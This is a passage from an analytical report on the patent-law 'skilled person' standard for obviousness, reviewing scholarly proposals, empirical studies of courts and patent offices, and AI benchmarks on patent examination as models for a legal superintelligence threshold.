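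Timing is another problem, because companies usually apply for a patent before they test a molecule in animals and ask to start human trials only after those tests. The patent office would have to wait. Permission to start trials is also weak evidence of commercial viability. According to industry figures that Ni cites, only 12% of candidates that enter clinical trials win U.S. approval.

Other scholars would keep the obviousness test but give the skilled person a smaller part in it. Daniele Fabris (2020) would rely more on evidence that an invention met a long-standing need. Ni replies that if a new AI model suddenly lets several companies meet the need at once, the earlier delay is weak evidence of how hard the invention was. Yuan Hao (2024) would reward people for finding a problem that nobody had noticed, and leave the solution to AI. But AI can find unnoticed problems too. The Federal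 Circuit has also held that an invention may be obvious even if the inventor's problem was unknown, provided that skilled people had another reason to arrive at the invention.

The simplest proposal is to refuse patents on inventions that AI develops. Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu, whom Reinbold discusses, think companies could rely on being first to market and on digital protection against copying instead of patents. Reinbold considers this too blunt while people still contribute a good deal to inventions. Any such rule would also require someone to decide how much of each invention came from the AI.

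### Which objections has AI progress weakened?

Reinbold's view of AI is the most outdated. In 2020, Reinbold wrote that AI could not think creatively or independently, and treated the user's choice of algorithm and data as the main human contribution. By late 2026, AI systems could carry out long research tasks with little supervision and had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Many users now describe a problem to a general-purpose model in ordinary language and choose neither the algorithm nor the training data, so Reinbold's three questions have little to apply to.

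Perritt's claim that AI cannot have flashes of insight is also harder to defend. If a machine that solves a famous problem has had an insight, the claim is wrong. If it has instead searched methodically through a huge number of possibilities, then methodical search can reach results that people had expected only from insight. Either way, a human inventor's flash of insight is poor evidence that an ordinary machine would have missed the idea.

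Ni wrote in 2026 that fully automated inventive machines were still distant. This is now doubtful in fields where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or software. It is still reasonable for drug development, because someone has to make the molecule and test it in animals and people. Ni's point about private data also still holds, since better reasoning doesn't give a company its competitors' test results.

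Faster progress has made some of the practical objections stronger. A model may be the best for only a few months, so a court applying Gurgula's design would have to date each release carefully. The market shares in Abbott's proposal would be out of date almost as soon as the patent office collected them. Abbott's endpoint also requires the machine in ordinary use to be the best one, which it is not as long as the leading developers have better models than they release.

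## How has the standard performed in litigation?

American judges seldom write as if the choice of skilled person affects who wins, though the proposals to replace the skilled person with a team, an AI user or a machine all assume that it does. Most judges say little about who the skilled person is and give few reasons for their view of what this person would have known or done.

A test built on an imaginary person can go wrong in three ways. Judges may never define the person, they may define the person but decide the case on other grounds, or decision-makers who share a definition may still disagree about what the person would have done. There is good evidence that judges rarely explain their definitions and that examiners and judges often disagree. The evidence that the definition makes no difference is much weaker, because the parties rarely argue about the definition.

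### What judges write

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen carried out the first large study of how American courts use the skilled person. In early 2021, they searched CourtListener, an online database of court opinions, for opinions that contained the word "patent" and a phrase such as "ordinary skill" or "skilled in the art". They found 7,053 opinions from across American history and picked 690 at random, including 367 from appeal courts, for a team of coders to read. As a check, more than one coder read 200 of the opinions, and the coders agreed on about 90% of the answers.

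Over half of the 690 opinions used the skilled person standard to judge obviousness. A quarter used the standard to interpret a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers.

The coders reviewed 500 opinions and found 318 that made at least one ruling about the skilled person. They graded the reasoning behind each ruling as shallow, moderate or deep. In a shallow example from 1965, the court was "more than satisfied" that a skilled person could prepare the antiviral substance interferon from the patent's instructions, but did not describe that person. In a moderate example, a trial judge used a computer dictionary to show that a skilled person would take "record" to mean an item in a database. In a deep example from 2013, the Federal Circuit described an electrical engineer with a bachelor's degree and several years of relevant experience. It then relied on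 expert testimony that the combination this engineer was supposed to have thought of would not have worked.

Moderate support appeared in 12% of trial court opinions and 6% of appellate ones. Deep support appeared in no more than 3% of either, so at least 85% of the trial court opinions and 91% of the appellate ones were shallow. Judges also rarely used the Federal Circuit's factors for setting the level of skill. The factor they used most often, the type of problems that people in the field encounter, came up in just over 4% of the opinions with a ruling.

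In 580 opinions, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found no significant relationship between how far apart an invention's fields were and how much judges discussed the standard. They measured distance by how rarely the patent office's technical categories appear together on a patent. One might expect judges to take more care when an invention combines distant fields, because it is then less clear whose skill counts. But distance is a narrow measure of complexity, since a very difficult invention within a single field would score low.

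They also examined whether courts referred to the skilled person more often after *KSR*, the U.S. Supreme Court decision that gave that person ordinary creativity. Courts used an average of 1.45 phrases about the skilled person per thousand words in the five years before the decision and 1.68 in the five years after, an increase of about 16%. Two later Supreme Court decisions, one on how clear a patent's claims must be and the other on how appeal courts should review a trial judge's reading of them, had no detectable effect.

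*KSR* also allowed judges to use common sense, and they took up this option more readily. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite figures from Holte and Sichelman, who found that reliance on common sense in obviousness decisions rose from 3% before *KSR* to 20% in trial courts and 21% in the Federal Circuit. Judges are supposed to apply the skilled person's common sense, but a judge who has not said who that person is can easily apply their own instead.

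### What the counts leave out

Counting phrases is a crude way to measure how much thought a judge gave the standard. A judge may repeat "person of ordinary skill" simply because the legal rule contains it. The number of mentions correlated only moderately with the coders' grades (0.57).

Holbrook and Janis (2024), in *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA*, point out that the study could also make the opposite error, recording low engagement when a judge carefully sifted extensive conflicting evidence about the skilled person but reported the conclusion in a sentence or two. This objection applies to the coders' grades as well as to the counts, because both depend on what the judge wrote.

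The sample also mixes very different cases. The Federal Circuit listed its factors in 1983, so judges in older cases had no such list. And a judge deciding only what "record" means has less need to discuss engineers' education than one deciding whether an invention was obvious. The 4% figure therefore probably understates how often judges use the factors in obviousness cases today. But the true figure would have to be far higher than 4% before one could say that judges usually explain how they set the level of skill.

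Requiring courts to explain more would not always lead them to define the skilled person correctly. The study's instructions to coders included a 1975 case about a food slicer as an example of proper reasoning. The trial judge decided that the skilled person was someone who slices food, and gave four reasons, including that an engineer would rarely need such a device. Two years later, the appeal court explained in the same case that the skilled person is "not the user of the solution", so the judge had chosen the wrong person despite his careful reasoning.

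Courts also tend to use one skilled person for every purpose. Just over 35% of the 690 opinions mentioned the skilled person in connection with more than one legal question. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found no explicit distinction between the two skilled persons when a court had to decide both whether an invention was obvious and whether the patent taught people how to make it. They would prefer a researcher for the first question and a user with less practical know-how for the second. Holbrook and Janis doubt that this would help, because scientists who reproduce other people's work are often the same ones who innovate, and a jury answering both questions would struggle to keep the two hypothetical people separate.

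Without an explanation, companies cannot tell in advance whose knowledge a court will use, and later judges have little to build on. Mandel goes further in *The Non-Obvious Problem*, arguing that the standard is indeterminate, and so both too high and too low, partly because nobody has defined the baseline level of skill or how far above it an invention must be. A court could describe the skilled engineer perfectly and still not know how much better than that engineer's work an invention has to be. A superintelligence threshold would have the same two gaps if it didn't specify both the people used for comparison and how far a system must exceed them.

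### Why parties seldom argue about it

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen also read the written arguments, or briefs, in 101 of the appeals. The briefs mentioned the skilled person 85% of the time, usually just to state a legal rule. Only 12 briefs, in 11 of the cases, argued about how the lower court had treated the skilled person, and ten of these argued that the court got the facts or the law wrong.

Dissenting judges were not much more interested. Of 65 dissents that mentioned the skilled person, 12 engaged with the facts or law concerning that person. Some of these dissenters complained that their colleagues had ignored the skilled person in practice. In a 2004 case about a hairbrush, Judge Newman objected that nobody had explained why a designer of hairbrushes would look at toothbrushes for ideas.

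Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, suggests that the parties may be behaving sensibly. Courts limit the length of briefs and trials, so lawyers must choose their best points. A challenger who needs clear and convincing evidence may do better with an old patent or a technical article than with an expert's testimony about a hypothetical engineer, which is produced for the trial and may be selective or coloured by hindsight.

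The level of skill is sometimes undisputed or makes no apparent difference to the outcome. Golden cites cases in which both sides accepted the same level, and a 2020 dispute between two medical testing companies, Quest and Labcorp, which proposed slightly different definitions but agreed that the analysis would come out the same. In *McCoy*, the oil drilling case, the patent's owner objected to a skilled person with access to experts, but could not point to any place where expert knowledge had led the patent board to a wrong conclusion.

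Golden also doubts that a precise definition would tell a judge much. Suppose a court decides that the skilled person has a degree in mechanical engineering and at least four years' experience designing plows. A judge who has never designed a plow still doesn't know what this person would find obvious. The judge has to learn that from documents and experts, and after that the exact number of years may no longer matter.

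Agreement between the parties explains the short opinions better than neglect by judges does, though this is partly conjecture. Golden gives examples and asks for more research, but doesn't measure how often the parties agree. Lawyers may also avoid the subject because they have noticed that judges don't care about it.

### Does the definition affect the result?

Appeal courts seldom reverse a decision because of the skilled person's identity. Among the appeals with a ruling on the skilled person, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found that the court rejected the lower court's factual findings about the person in 4.5% and its legal definition in under 1%. In 16%, it disagreed with the lower court about what the person would have done, such as whether they would have combined two documents.

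Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen compare the low figures with an earlier study of the Federal Circuit covering 2000 to 2007. In that study, the average reversal rate was 18%, excluding disputes over the meaning of claims, and the lowest rate for any issue was just under 10%. They take the difference as a sign that the skilled person matters less in practice than in theory.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 4.5% is a share of appeals in which the skilled person came up in some ruling, and in most of those nobody may have challenged the lower court's view of the person. If parties raise such a challenge in about 10% of appeals, as the sample of briefs suggests, and courts reverse on the facts in 4.5%, then over 40% of challenges could succeed. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases and the number of briefs is small. But the definition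 could still matter a great deal when a party contests it, even if the overall reversal rate is low.

The choice of skilled person can change the result. In *Daiichi*, the ear-drop case, the trial judge chose a family doctor, and the result changed when the Federal Circuit chose a specialist instead. In *KSR*, by contrast, the courts disagreed about what the engineer would have done. The gap between 4.5% and 16% suggests that disputes like the one in *KSR* are more common.

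Holbrook and Janis regard *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court barely mentioned the skilled person, as a worse example of neglect. The case was about whether a patent taught enough, not whether the invention was obvious. Amgen had claimed a class of antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. The class arguably had millions of members, and the patent gave the structures of 26. To find the others, scientists could either generate a wide range of candidates and screen each one, or alter the amino acids of antibodies known to work and test the new versions.

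The Court dismissed these methods as "little more than two research assignments" and held that the patent did not teach enough. It relied on its old decisions about the telegraph, the incandescent lamp and a starch glue for wood veneer. Holbrook and Janis complain that the Court never asked whether the screening was onerous or routine for antibody scientists. In *Kubin*, the gene case, the Federal Circuit had treated this sort of fact as important.

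*Amgen* is good evidence that a court can decide a case about skilled people without considering their skill in any detail. A closer look might have led to the same result, since the skilled scientist could also have found it too hard to make millions of antibodies by trial and error. The Court had done something similar in two obviousness cases, from 1969 and 1976, when it asked whether a combination of old parts had "synergism", meaning roughly that the whole did more than the parts, and did not seriously analyze the skilled person.

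When the parties do raise the issue, decision-makers can give it proper attention. Holbrook and Janis point to a 2021 patent board decision in a dispute involving the medical device maker Medtronic. The board considered at length whether the patent's description or its claims determine who the skilled person is, and chose the description.

### Hindsight in the experiments

A court may define the skilled person well and still misjudge what would have been obvious to them because of hindsight bias. Researchers can measure this bias by giving one group of people a technical problem and another group the same problem with its solution, then asking both groups whether a solution would have been obvious beforehand. If the second group says yes more often, knowing the solution has affected its judgment.

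In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) reported the first experimental demonstration of hindsight bias in patent law. The bias was stronger than lawyers had expected and stronger than in other kinds of legal judgment. A jury instruction that described the bias and warned against it did not reduce its effect. Participants did no better as a group than individually. Judges appear to be about as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less so.

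Patent lawyers usually hope to correct hindsight with evidence of what happened outside the courtroom. An 1897 case about a sewing machine shows the appeal. The improvement looked very simple to the judges, but its eventual owner, Singer, had used an inferior design from 1865 to 1879. For several years Singer had made machines with braces that it could readily have adapted, and none of its vast number of skilled workers had thought of the change. Singer later put the improvement in more than nine million machines. The court concluded that the improvement could not have been obvious.

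This is about as close as a court can get to watching ordinary workers face the problem. But Mandel found that giving decision-makers this general kind of evidence does not eliminate the bias.

*Patently Non-Obvious II*, published while *KSR* was before the Supreme Court, reports a second experiment, in which Mandel tested the "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" rule. Critics said the rule let through too many trivial patents, and its defenders said it prevented hindsight. Mandel found support for neither side. Mock jurors instructed on the rule were no more likely to find an invention non-obvious than those who weren't, and they showed the same hindsight bias. The results were the same whether or not the prior art in the scenario suggested combining the known parts.

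The results are more persuasive about jurors than about appeal judges. A mock juror may not know how to apply a subtle legal rule, whereas the Federal Circuit had applied it for decades and had to explain its decisions in writing. In *KSR*, the Federal Circuit's strict version of the rule led to a different result from the trial judge's. Lemley and Durie (2008) thought such strictness had led the Federal Circuit to several results that "defied common sense", including its decision in *KSR*.

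Mandel's preferred remedy was to divide the decision where possible, so that people assess the prior art before they learn what the inventor did. This follows from the experiments, because if a warning doesn't work, it is better to withhold the answer. But this is hard to do in a real trial, where the jury usually has to know what the patent covers to decide whether the defendant infringed it.

The bias is also a reason to be careful with studies of agreement. If every judge has seen the solution, they may all wrongly agree that it was obvious.

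### The same invention in five patent offices

Companies often apply for a patent on the same invention in several countries, which provides a natural test of how far examiners agree. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) covers more than a million applications for 408,133 inventions. Companies had filed matching applications for each invention between 2000 and 2006 in at least two of the five largest patent offices (Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China).

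For 31.3% of the inventions, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused. Refusals include some applications that companies withdrew after an unfavourable search report from the European office. Where a company had applied in exactly two offices, both granted the patent 68% of the time, both refused it 5% of the time, and one granted it and the other refused 28% of the time.

Two offices can disagree because one is stricter or because one has made a mistake. To separate these causes, de Rassenfosse and colleagues assumed that each invention has a fixed amount of merit, *m*, and that each office has its own standard, *s*. The office grants a patent when

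m + e ≥ s,

where *e* is a chance element, such as the examiner's mood or reading of the law. The standard also shifts a little with features of the application, such as the number of claims. Because at least two offices had examined each invention, the researchers could estimate the merit of each invention and the standard of each office together.

Suppose China grants a patent and Japan refuses it. If the invention's estimated merit lies above China's standard and below Japan's, each office applied its own standard correctly. If it lies below both standards, China was wrong to grant the patent.

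On this basis, 20.8% of all inventions had conflicting results because the offices applied different standards, and 10.5% because at least one office departed from its own standard. The table shows what happened to the patents each office granted.

| Office | Applications granted | Share of its patents refused elsewhere | Because this office was more lenient | Because this office made a mistake | Because another office made a mistake |
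|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 72.2% | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Europe | 76.8% | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| South Korea | 84.4% | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| United States | 91.4% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| China | 96.3% | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

Japan had the strictest standard and also the largest share of mistaken grants. An office with a very low standard rarely grants a patent by mistake, because almost every application meets it. China's 0.2% rate of mistaken grants therefore doesn't show that its examiners were fifty times more careful than Japan's.

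The study supports the view that decision-makers disagree, but mostly in a predictable way. An American company could expect Japan to be harder to satisfy than the United States, but would have more trouble predicting either office's mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster found that grants that broke an office's own standard were generally more common in newer fields, such as software and biotechnology, than in traditional ones, such as mechanical engineering. This suggests that any comparator used in AI would also be prone to such errors.

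None of this evidence isolates the effect of the skilled-person standard. Examiners also refuse patents because an invention is not new or because the application explains too little, and the offices work under different laws. Applicants from an office's own region also tended to do better there. This may be because of prejudice or because local companies try harder in their home market, and neither has anything to do with how skilled an ordinary engineer is.

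The model also cannot detect a mistake that every office makes, because it counts the offices as right whenever they all agree. They might all have missed the same document or been influenced by hindsight. The mistake rates are therefore best read as a measure of inconsistency between offices.

### When patents reach court

Courts find far more fault with patents than examiners do. De Rassenfosse and colleagues review the older evidence. Allison and Lemley found in 1998 that courts had invalidated about half of 299 litigated patents. Zischka and Henkel found an invalidity rate of 75% in appeals at Germany's Federal Patent Court between 2000 and 2012. Early research on reviews by the American patent board also suggested that its invalidity rate might be quite high.

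These rates are weak evidence about ordinary patents, because only about 0.1% of patents are litigated to trial and the parties tend to settle the clear cases. Miller tried to correct for this in 2013 by comparing 980 patents that courts had ruled on with 1,960 others, and estimated that 28% of all American patents were invalid. The correction was incomplete because it accounted for the choice between trial and settlement but not for what leads people to dispute a patent.

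The figures also cover every ground of invalidity, so an invalid patent may have failed because the invention was not new or was poorly explained, rather than because it was obvious.

Even when a court strikes down a patent for obviousness, it does not necessarily disagree with the examiner about the skilled person, because it may have better evidence. A competitor with millions of dollars at stake can search much longer than an examiner can, and may find a document that an examiner would not have found. In *KSR*, the examiner had not seen the earlier pedal with a fixed pivot.

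Disagreements are clearest when two bodies look at much the same evidence. In a 2013 study of European patent litigation, Cremers and colleagues found that appeal courts overturned the first decision in about 30% of appealed suits. These suits are again a selected group, because the losing side is more likely to appeal when it has a chance of winning. The most relevant figure may be the 16% of American appeals in which the court took a different view of what the skilled person would do, since it concerns the comparator itself.

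### A vague standard that has lasted

The best argument for the skilled person standard is that it has survived enormous changes in technology. Holbrook and Janis trace it to the first American patent statute, from 1790, which required an inventor to explain the invention well enough for "a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make it. Courts have since applied the same basic idea to doorknobs, aeroplanes, car pedals, genes and heart monitors. Congress has rewritten the statute several times but has never had to list the tools or knowledge of each trade.

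If the 1952 Act had described a chemist's equipment, judges would soon have had to apply an outdated description or wait for a new statute. Because the Act used a general phrase, they could hear evidence about what chemists were doing at the time of each invention. The Supreme Court noted this continuity in *Amgen*, when it said that the case might involve new technology but "the legal principle is the same".

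*Amgen* also weakens the argument that the standard has lasted two centuries because it adapts well. The Court kept the principle the same partly by leaving the skills of antibody scientists out of its analysis. Holbrook and Janis object that the ordinary worker's skills have changed along with the technology, and that a comparison with lamps and glue ignores this. The standard may instead have lasted because judges can decide cases without paying it much attention.

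The standard has adapted to new tools in some cases but not in others. The Federal Circuit took cloning tools into account in *Kubin*, but only after *KSR* had changed the law. The statute's wording also allowed the opposite approach, which the court took in *Deuel*. The survival of this wording shows that a legislature can leave the details to judges without repeatedly amending the law. It doesn't show that judges have usually got the details right, and Mandel's experiments are a reason to think that they often have not.

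Patent law can also work with a fairly vague standard. Since so few patents go to trial, courts rarely have to decide exactly what the standard's limits are, and a company that is unsure about a patent can buy a licence, settle or design around it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that not knowing whether a patent will survive can still discourage companies from developing the invention. But a wrong decision usually affects one invention for at most 20 years, and somebody with enough money at stake can ask a court to reconsider it.

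## Can the skilled person be measured instead of imagined?

The skilled person can be measured only in part. A court can look at what real people did when they faced the same problem, and researchers can now put the problem to an AI model. This evidence can show what particular people or machines achieved with particular tools, but someone still has to decide which of them count as ordinary.

### Evidence from real events

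Lawyers call evidence about events outside the technical documents "secondary considerations". In *Graham*, the Supreme Court thought judges could handle this evidence more easily than technical facts because it mostly concerns economics and motives.

The failure of others is the evidence closest to an experiment. If capable people tried to solve a problem and couldn't, the solution probably wasn't obvious to them. But they may have failed because they ran out of money, or lacked a tool that came on sale a month before the inventor applied. Reinbold, whom Ni cites, suggests that courts could treat competitors as having the same knowledge, equipment and AI, but that would replace the real group with an imagined one.

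A long-felt need is a problem that people recognised for years without finding a solution. Courts date the need from when somebody had identified the problem and there is evidence of efforts to solve it. In a case involving the drug company Adapt Pharma, the Federal Circuit thought a need that began three years before the patent's date was too recent to outweigh strong evidence of obviousness. A need can also go unmet because the market is too small for anyone to try to meet it, so the evidence is most convincing when people wanted a solution and had tried and failed to find one.

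Courts can also consider whether competitors made the same invention independently at about the same time. If several did, it was probably within reach of people in the field, although the competitors may all have been unusually skilled.

Commercial success shows that buyers wanted the product. Courts look for a connection, or "nexus", between the success and what the patent claims, because a famous brand could explain the sales instead. Even with that connection, a product that any engineer could have designed can sell well. Commercial success is also little help to an examiner assessing a new drug, which usually goes on sale years after the patent is granted.

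Unexpected results are easier to measure, because a laboratory can compare the invention with its closest predecessor. A new kind of benefit counts for more than a larger amount of a known one. For instance, a drug might work about as well as chemists predicted but surprise them by not being addictive. A surprising result doesn't show that the invention was hard to reach, however. Mark Lemley argues that if something was obvious to try, it should remain obvious however surprising the result. A court also has to decide who would have been surprised, so it still has to refer to the skilled person.

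According to Ni, the Federal Circuit has rarely let secondary considerations overcome a strong technical case for obviousness. These considerations are most useful as a check on how a judge imagines the skilled person. If the judge thinks that person would quickly find what a whole industry missed for ten years, the judge is probably wrong.

### An archive of old models

A researcher can rerun an AI model, but not history. Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, suggest that the patent office could keep dated models as a record of what a skilled person could have obtained from AI. Examiners generally assess an application two or three years after filing, and by then developers may have withdrawn the models people were using when it was filed. The office could keep its own models, indexed by month or even by day, or copies of commercial ones. It could also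 ask Congress to require developers to keep their old models. An examiner would type simple requests into the model from the relevant date, as a curious skilled person might have done.

An archive would solve much of the problem of models trained on later information, because a model whose training ended before the filing date usually cannot have learned from the patent. The examiner would also have to block the model's access to the live internet, where it could look up the answer. The archived model would still lack anything published between the end of its training and the filing date, which the skilled person is presumed to know. The office could fix that by giving the model a search tool limited to documents published before the filing date.

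Haque and colleagues go too far when they say that an invention should be non-obvious "by definition" if the examiner can't easily replicate it with AI available at the time. The examiner may be bad at writing prompts. An engineer at a workbench might also notice something a chatbot would miss, especially in fields where ideas need physical testing.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an examiner who has read the application knows which words will lead the model to the answer. Haque and colleagues recognise this risk of hindsight, and suggest checking whether differently worded prompts give the same result and whether similar ones fail. It would be safer if someone who has never seen the application wrote the prompts, the same remedy Mandel proposed for human decision-makers.

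### How many tries?

Abbott proposes a reproducibility test for the machine standard. Under this test, an invention is more likely to be obvious if the machine that represents the skilled person can reproduce it without undue experimentation. Ni objects that it is hard to decide how many attempts to allow the machine.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing the invention each time someone asks. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent tries is

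1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of producing the invention on each independent try, its chance of producing it at least once is 64% in 50 tries and 98% in 200. The invention therefore looks inventive if the model gets one try and obvious if the same model gets 200.

Researchers can remove much of this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model gives only its most likely answer. *PatRe* (2026), a test of language models on patent examination, set the temperature to zero so that others could reproduce its results. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) found that modest changes in temperature or in the wording of a prompt altered models' answers on a patent attorney test.

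A temperature of zero is the wrong setting for a reproducibility test. An answer that has a 2% chance of appearing at an ordinary setting would never appear at zero, even though a researcher who asked 50 times at the ordinary setting would probably have seen it. A more informative test would run the model hundreds of times at the settings people normally used and report how often the invention appeared. The court would still have to decide how many attempts to allow.

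*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* argues against using a model's output as evidence of obviousness at all. The paper's reasons are that a solution a model could have generated is no more part of the prior art than a paper somebody could have written but didn't, and that using the output would mix a legal fiction with an experiment on a real tool. The point about prior art is right, but evidence of what people could do doesn't have to be prior art. American courts use the failure of others, which isn't prior art either, to test the same legal fiction.

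### Can probability stand for obviousness?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models*, Lee (2022) trained seven models on American patents and measured how many keystrokes each would save a person typing a new patent claim. Lee then asked, as an open question for legal scholars, whether such a model could serve as the skilled person. A claim would be obvious if the model assigned its text a high probability, and nonobvious otherwise.

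One of Lee's own examples shows the difficulty. In a claim for a system that cools part of an off-road vehicle, the next word was "duct", which the model ranked first with a probability of 22%. When the model generated its own continuation, it happened to produce "conduit", which it ranked fifth. A duct and a conduit are much the same thing, so the difference in probability reflects vocabulary and has little to do with engineering.

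Long texts are also improbable whatever they say. If a model gives each of the 100 words in a claim a 50% chance, the probability of the whole claim is

0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Averaging the probability per word would avoid this problem, but not the more serious problem of hindsight. The model predicts each word from all the earlier words of the claim, so by the middle its input already includes half of the solution.

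Lee's results also make it harder to choose a model, because they show that the largest isn't necessarily the best stand-in. The largest had 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but a model with 456 million saved the most keystrokes in one test and a model with 1.6 billion did best in another, both by small margins.

### Predicting what examiners decide

*PANORAMA* (2025) tested whether language models reach the same decisions as patent examiners. It gave 12 models patent claims and the passages of prior art that examiners had cited, and asked them whether the examiner had allowed the claim, rejected it as not new, or rejected it as obvious. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 45.4, compared with 32.3 for random guessing. GPT-4o tended to reject claims as obvious when it had to answer directly, but allowed most claims when it reasoned first.

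Training on examples of past decisions raised the scores of three small models to between 48 and 52, but that doesn't prove they had learned to judge inventions. *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026) found that existing methods for predicting novelty relied on misleading cues such as claim length. A trained model could pick up similar cues about obviousness.

*PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the outcome of appeals to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board on all legal grounds. The models read both sides' arguments, but not the board's opinion. OpenAI's o3 had the best result, about 61%. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board upholds the examiner in about 60% of appeals, so a program that always predicted a win for the examiner might do nearly as well. Adding the text of the patent's claims usually made the predictions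 worse, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the broad outcome fell from 50% to 30%.

These models were old by late 2026, so their low scores are poor evidence of what the best current models can do. If newer models score much higher, researchers will have to rule out memorization, because the decisions are public and may be in the training data.

A model that predicted examiners' decisions perfectly would reproduce their hindsight bias and inconsistencies. It would show how examiners decide, but the legal question is what an ordinary engineer would have found obvious.

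### The same appeals, 14 AI examiners

*The Patent Lottery* shows how much simulated examiners' decisions depend on their instructions. The researchers gave 100 real appeals to 14 simulated examiners, two for each of seven profiles. The profiles differed in traits such as strictness, seniority and readiness to combine earlier documents. Examiners with the most lenient profile granted the patent or asked for amendments in 99.5% of decisions, while those with the strictest did so in 7%. Increasing strictness alone cut the rate from 41.6% to 8%.

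The researchers had told strict examiners to resolve doubts by rejecting the application, which determined the direction of this effect but not its size. Disagreement was greatest at the obviousness stage, at 71% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 37% at the stage that assesses how clearly the patent describes the invention.

Readiness to combine documents is the trait in the experiment closest to the skilled person's ordinary creativity. An examiner who combines documents easily should find more inventions obvious, but the profile built this way was favourable 3.9 percentage points more often than the neutral one. So raising a number labelled as a human trait doesn't guarantee that the model will behave like a person with more of that trait.

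Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models on 50 of the appeals. The same profile was the most lenient on every model, but it granted 9% of the patents outright on one small model and 57% on DeepSeek-V3. Since the cases and the profile were the same, the difference came from the model, so a patent office that relied on such a system would partly set its standard when it chose a model.

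In 99 of the 100 appeals, at least one simulated examiner agreed with the direction of the board's real decision. Jang and colleagues admit that this is weak evidence by itself, because a sufficiently varied group will cover every possible outcome. They also did not vary the date, so the experiment can't show whether a model can imagine an engineer from 1995 and another from 2020.

A more modest use of a chatbot is to organise the argument about inventive step. *Experimenting with a prompt-based AI examiner for inventive step determination* (2026) gave a chatbot strict rules for identifying how an invention differs from the closest prior art and what benefit the difference brings. The rules made the reasoning easier to audit, but a human still had to check it.

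### Freelancers and forecasters

Outside patent law, researchers already compare AI systems with real skilled people. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that human professionals have already completed for pay. Most of these professionals came from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and they did not have to use a standard set of tools. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

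The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% means that the agent matched the original professional's work on 41.3% of the projects, not that it is better than 41.3% of freelancers. Each of those professionals may have been better or worse than a typical one. The human work is also fixed, so an agent from late 2026 is compared with work that people finished by 2025, using the tools they had then. If freelancers now do better work with AI, the index will overstate how well the agent compares with them.

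Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses a different kind of human comparator. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses its professionals for their record of accurate forecasts, so they are far from ordinary. Both teams stated how likely they thought various events were. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is roughly

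100 × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the probability the professionals gave to what actually happened and *q* is the probability the bots gave to it. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports an average lead of 0.26 points for the professionals, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. On this scale, a 20-point lead means giving the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

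Forecasting avoids the two biggest problems with patent experiments. Nobody knows the outcome when the teams make their predictions, so there is no hindsight, and no model can have learned the outcome from its training data. The people also use present-day tools. But the margin doesn't show how much the professionals relied on AI themselves, and if they relied on it heavily, the contest compared AI with people who were using AI.

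The result also depends on which people take part. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or machine, and AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. At about the same time, AI tied with a selected team in another contest on the platform.

### What a sample cannot decide

No published study appears to have asked a representative sample of ordinary practitioners to solve the problems behind real patents. A patent office could do this for recent applications by giving, say, 20 randomly chosen engineers the prior art, the problem and the tools common on the filing date, but not the solution. If it waited ten years, it would struggle to find engineers who hadn't learned the solution.

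If three of the 20 engineers find the invention, that is 15%, but with so few people the true share in the field could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Testing 500 engineers would narrow the range, but it would not settle whether an invention is obvious when 15% of engineers can find it or only when half can.

Sampling would replace a judge's guess about engineers with evidence of what they can do and how much they differ. In *Daiichi*, the ear-drop case, it could have shown how family doctors and ear specialists each understood the article on ciprofloxacin, but the court would still have had to choose which group to treat as the skilled person.

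Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, developed a test of whether two bodies of work differ by more than chance. It often needs only seven to 20 texts from each. The test can detect a difference but does not measure how hard that difference was to achieve. They leave the choice of which works to compare to legal argument.

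## What carries over to a legal threshold for superintelligence?

Patent law settles several questions about its comparator that sponsors of superintelligence bans have mostly left open. A patent court has to specify the skilled person's field, level of skill, available tools and the date at which that skill is judged, and it hears evidence from opposing sides. A legislature could copy much of this. Letting the comparator rise with technology, as patent law does, is riskier because the law would then allow increasingly powerful systems.

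### Four definitions

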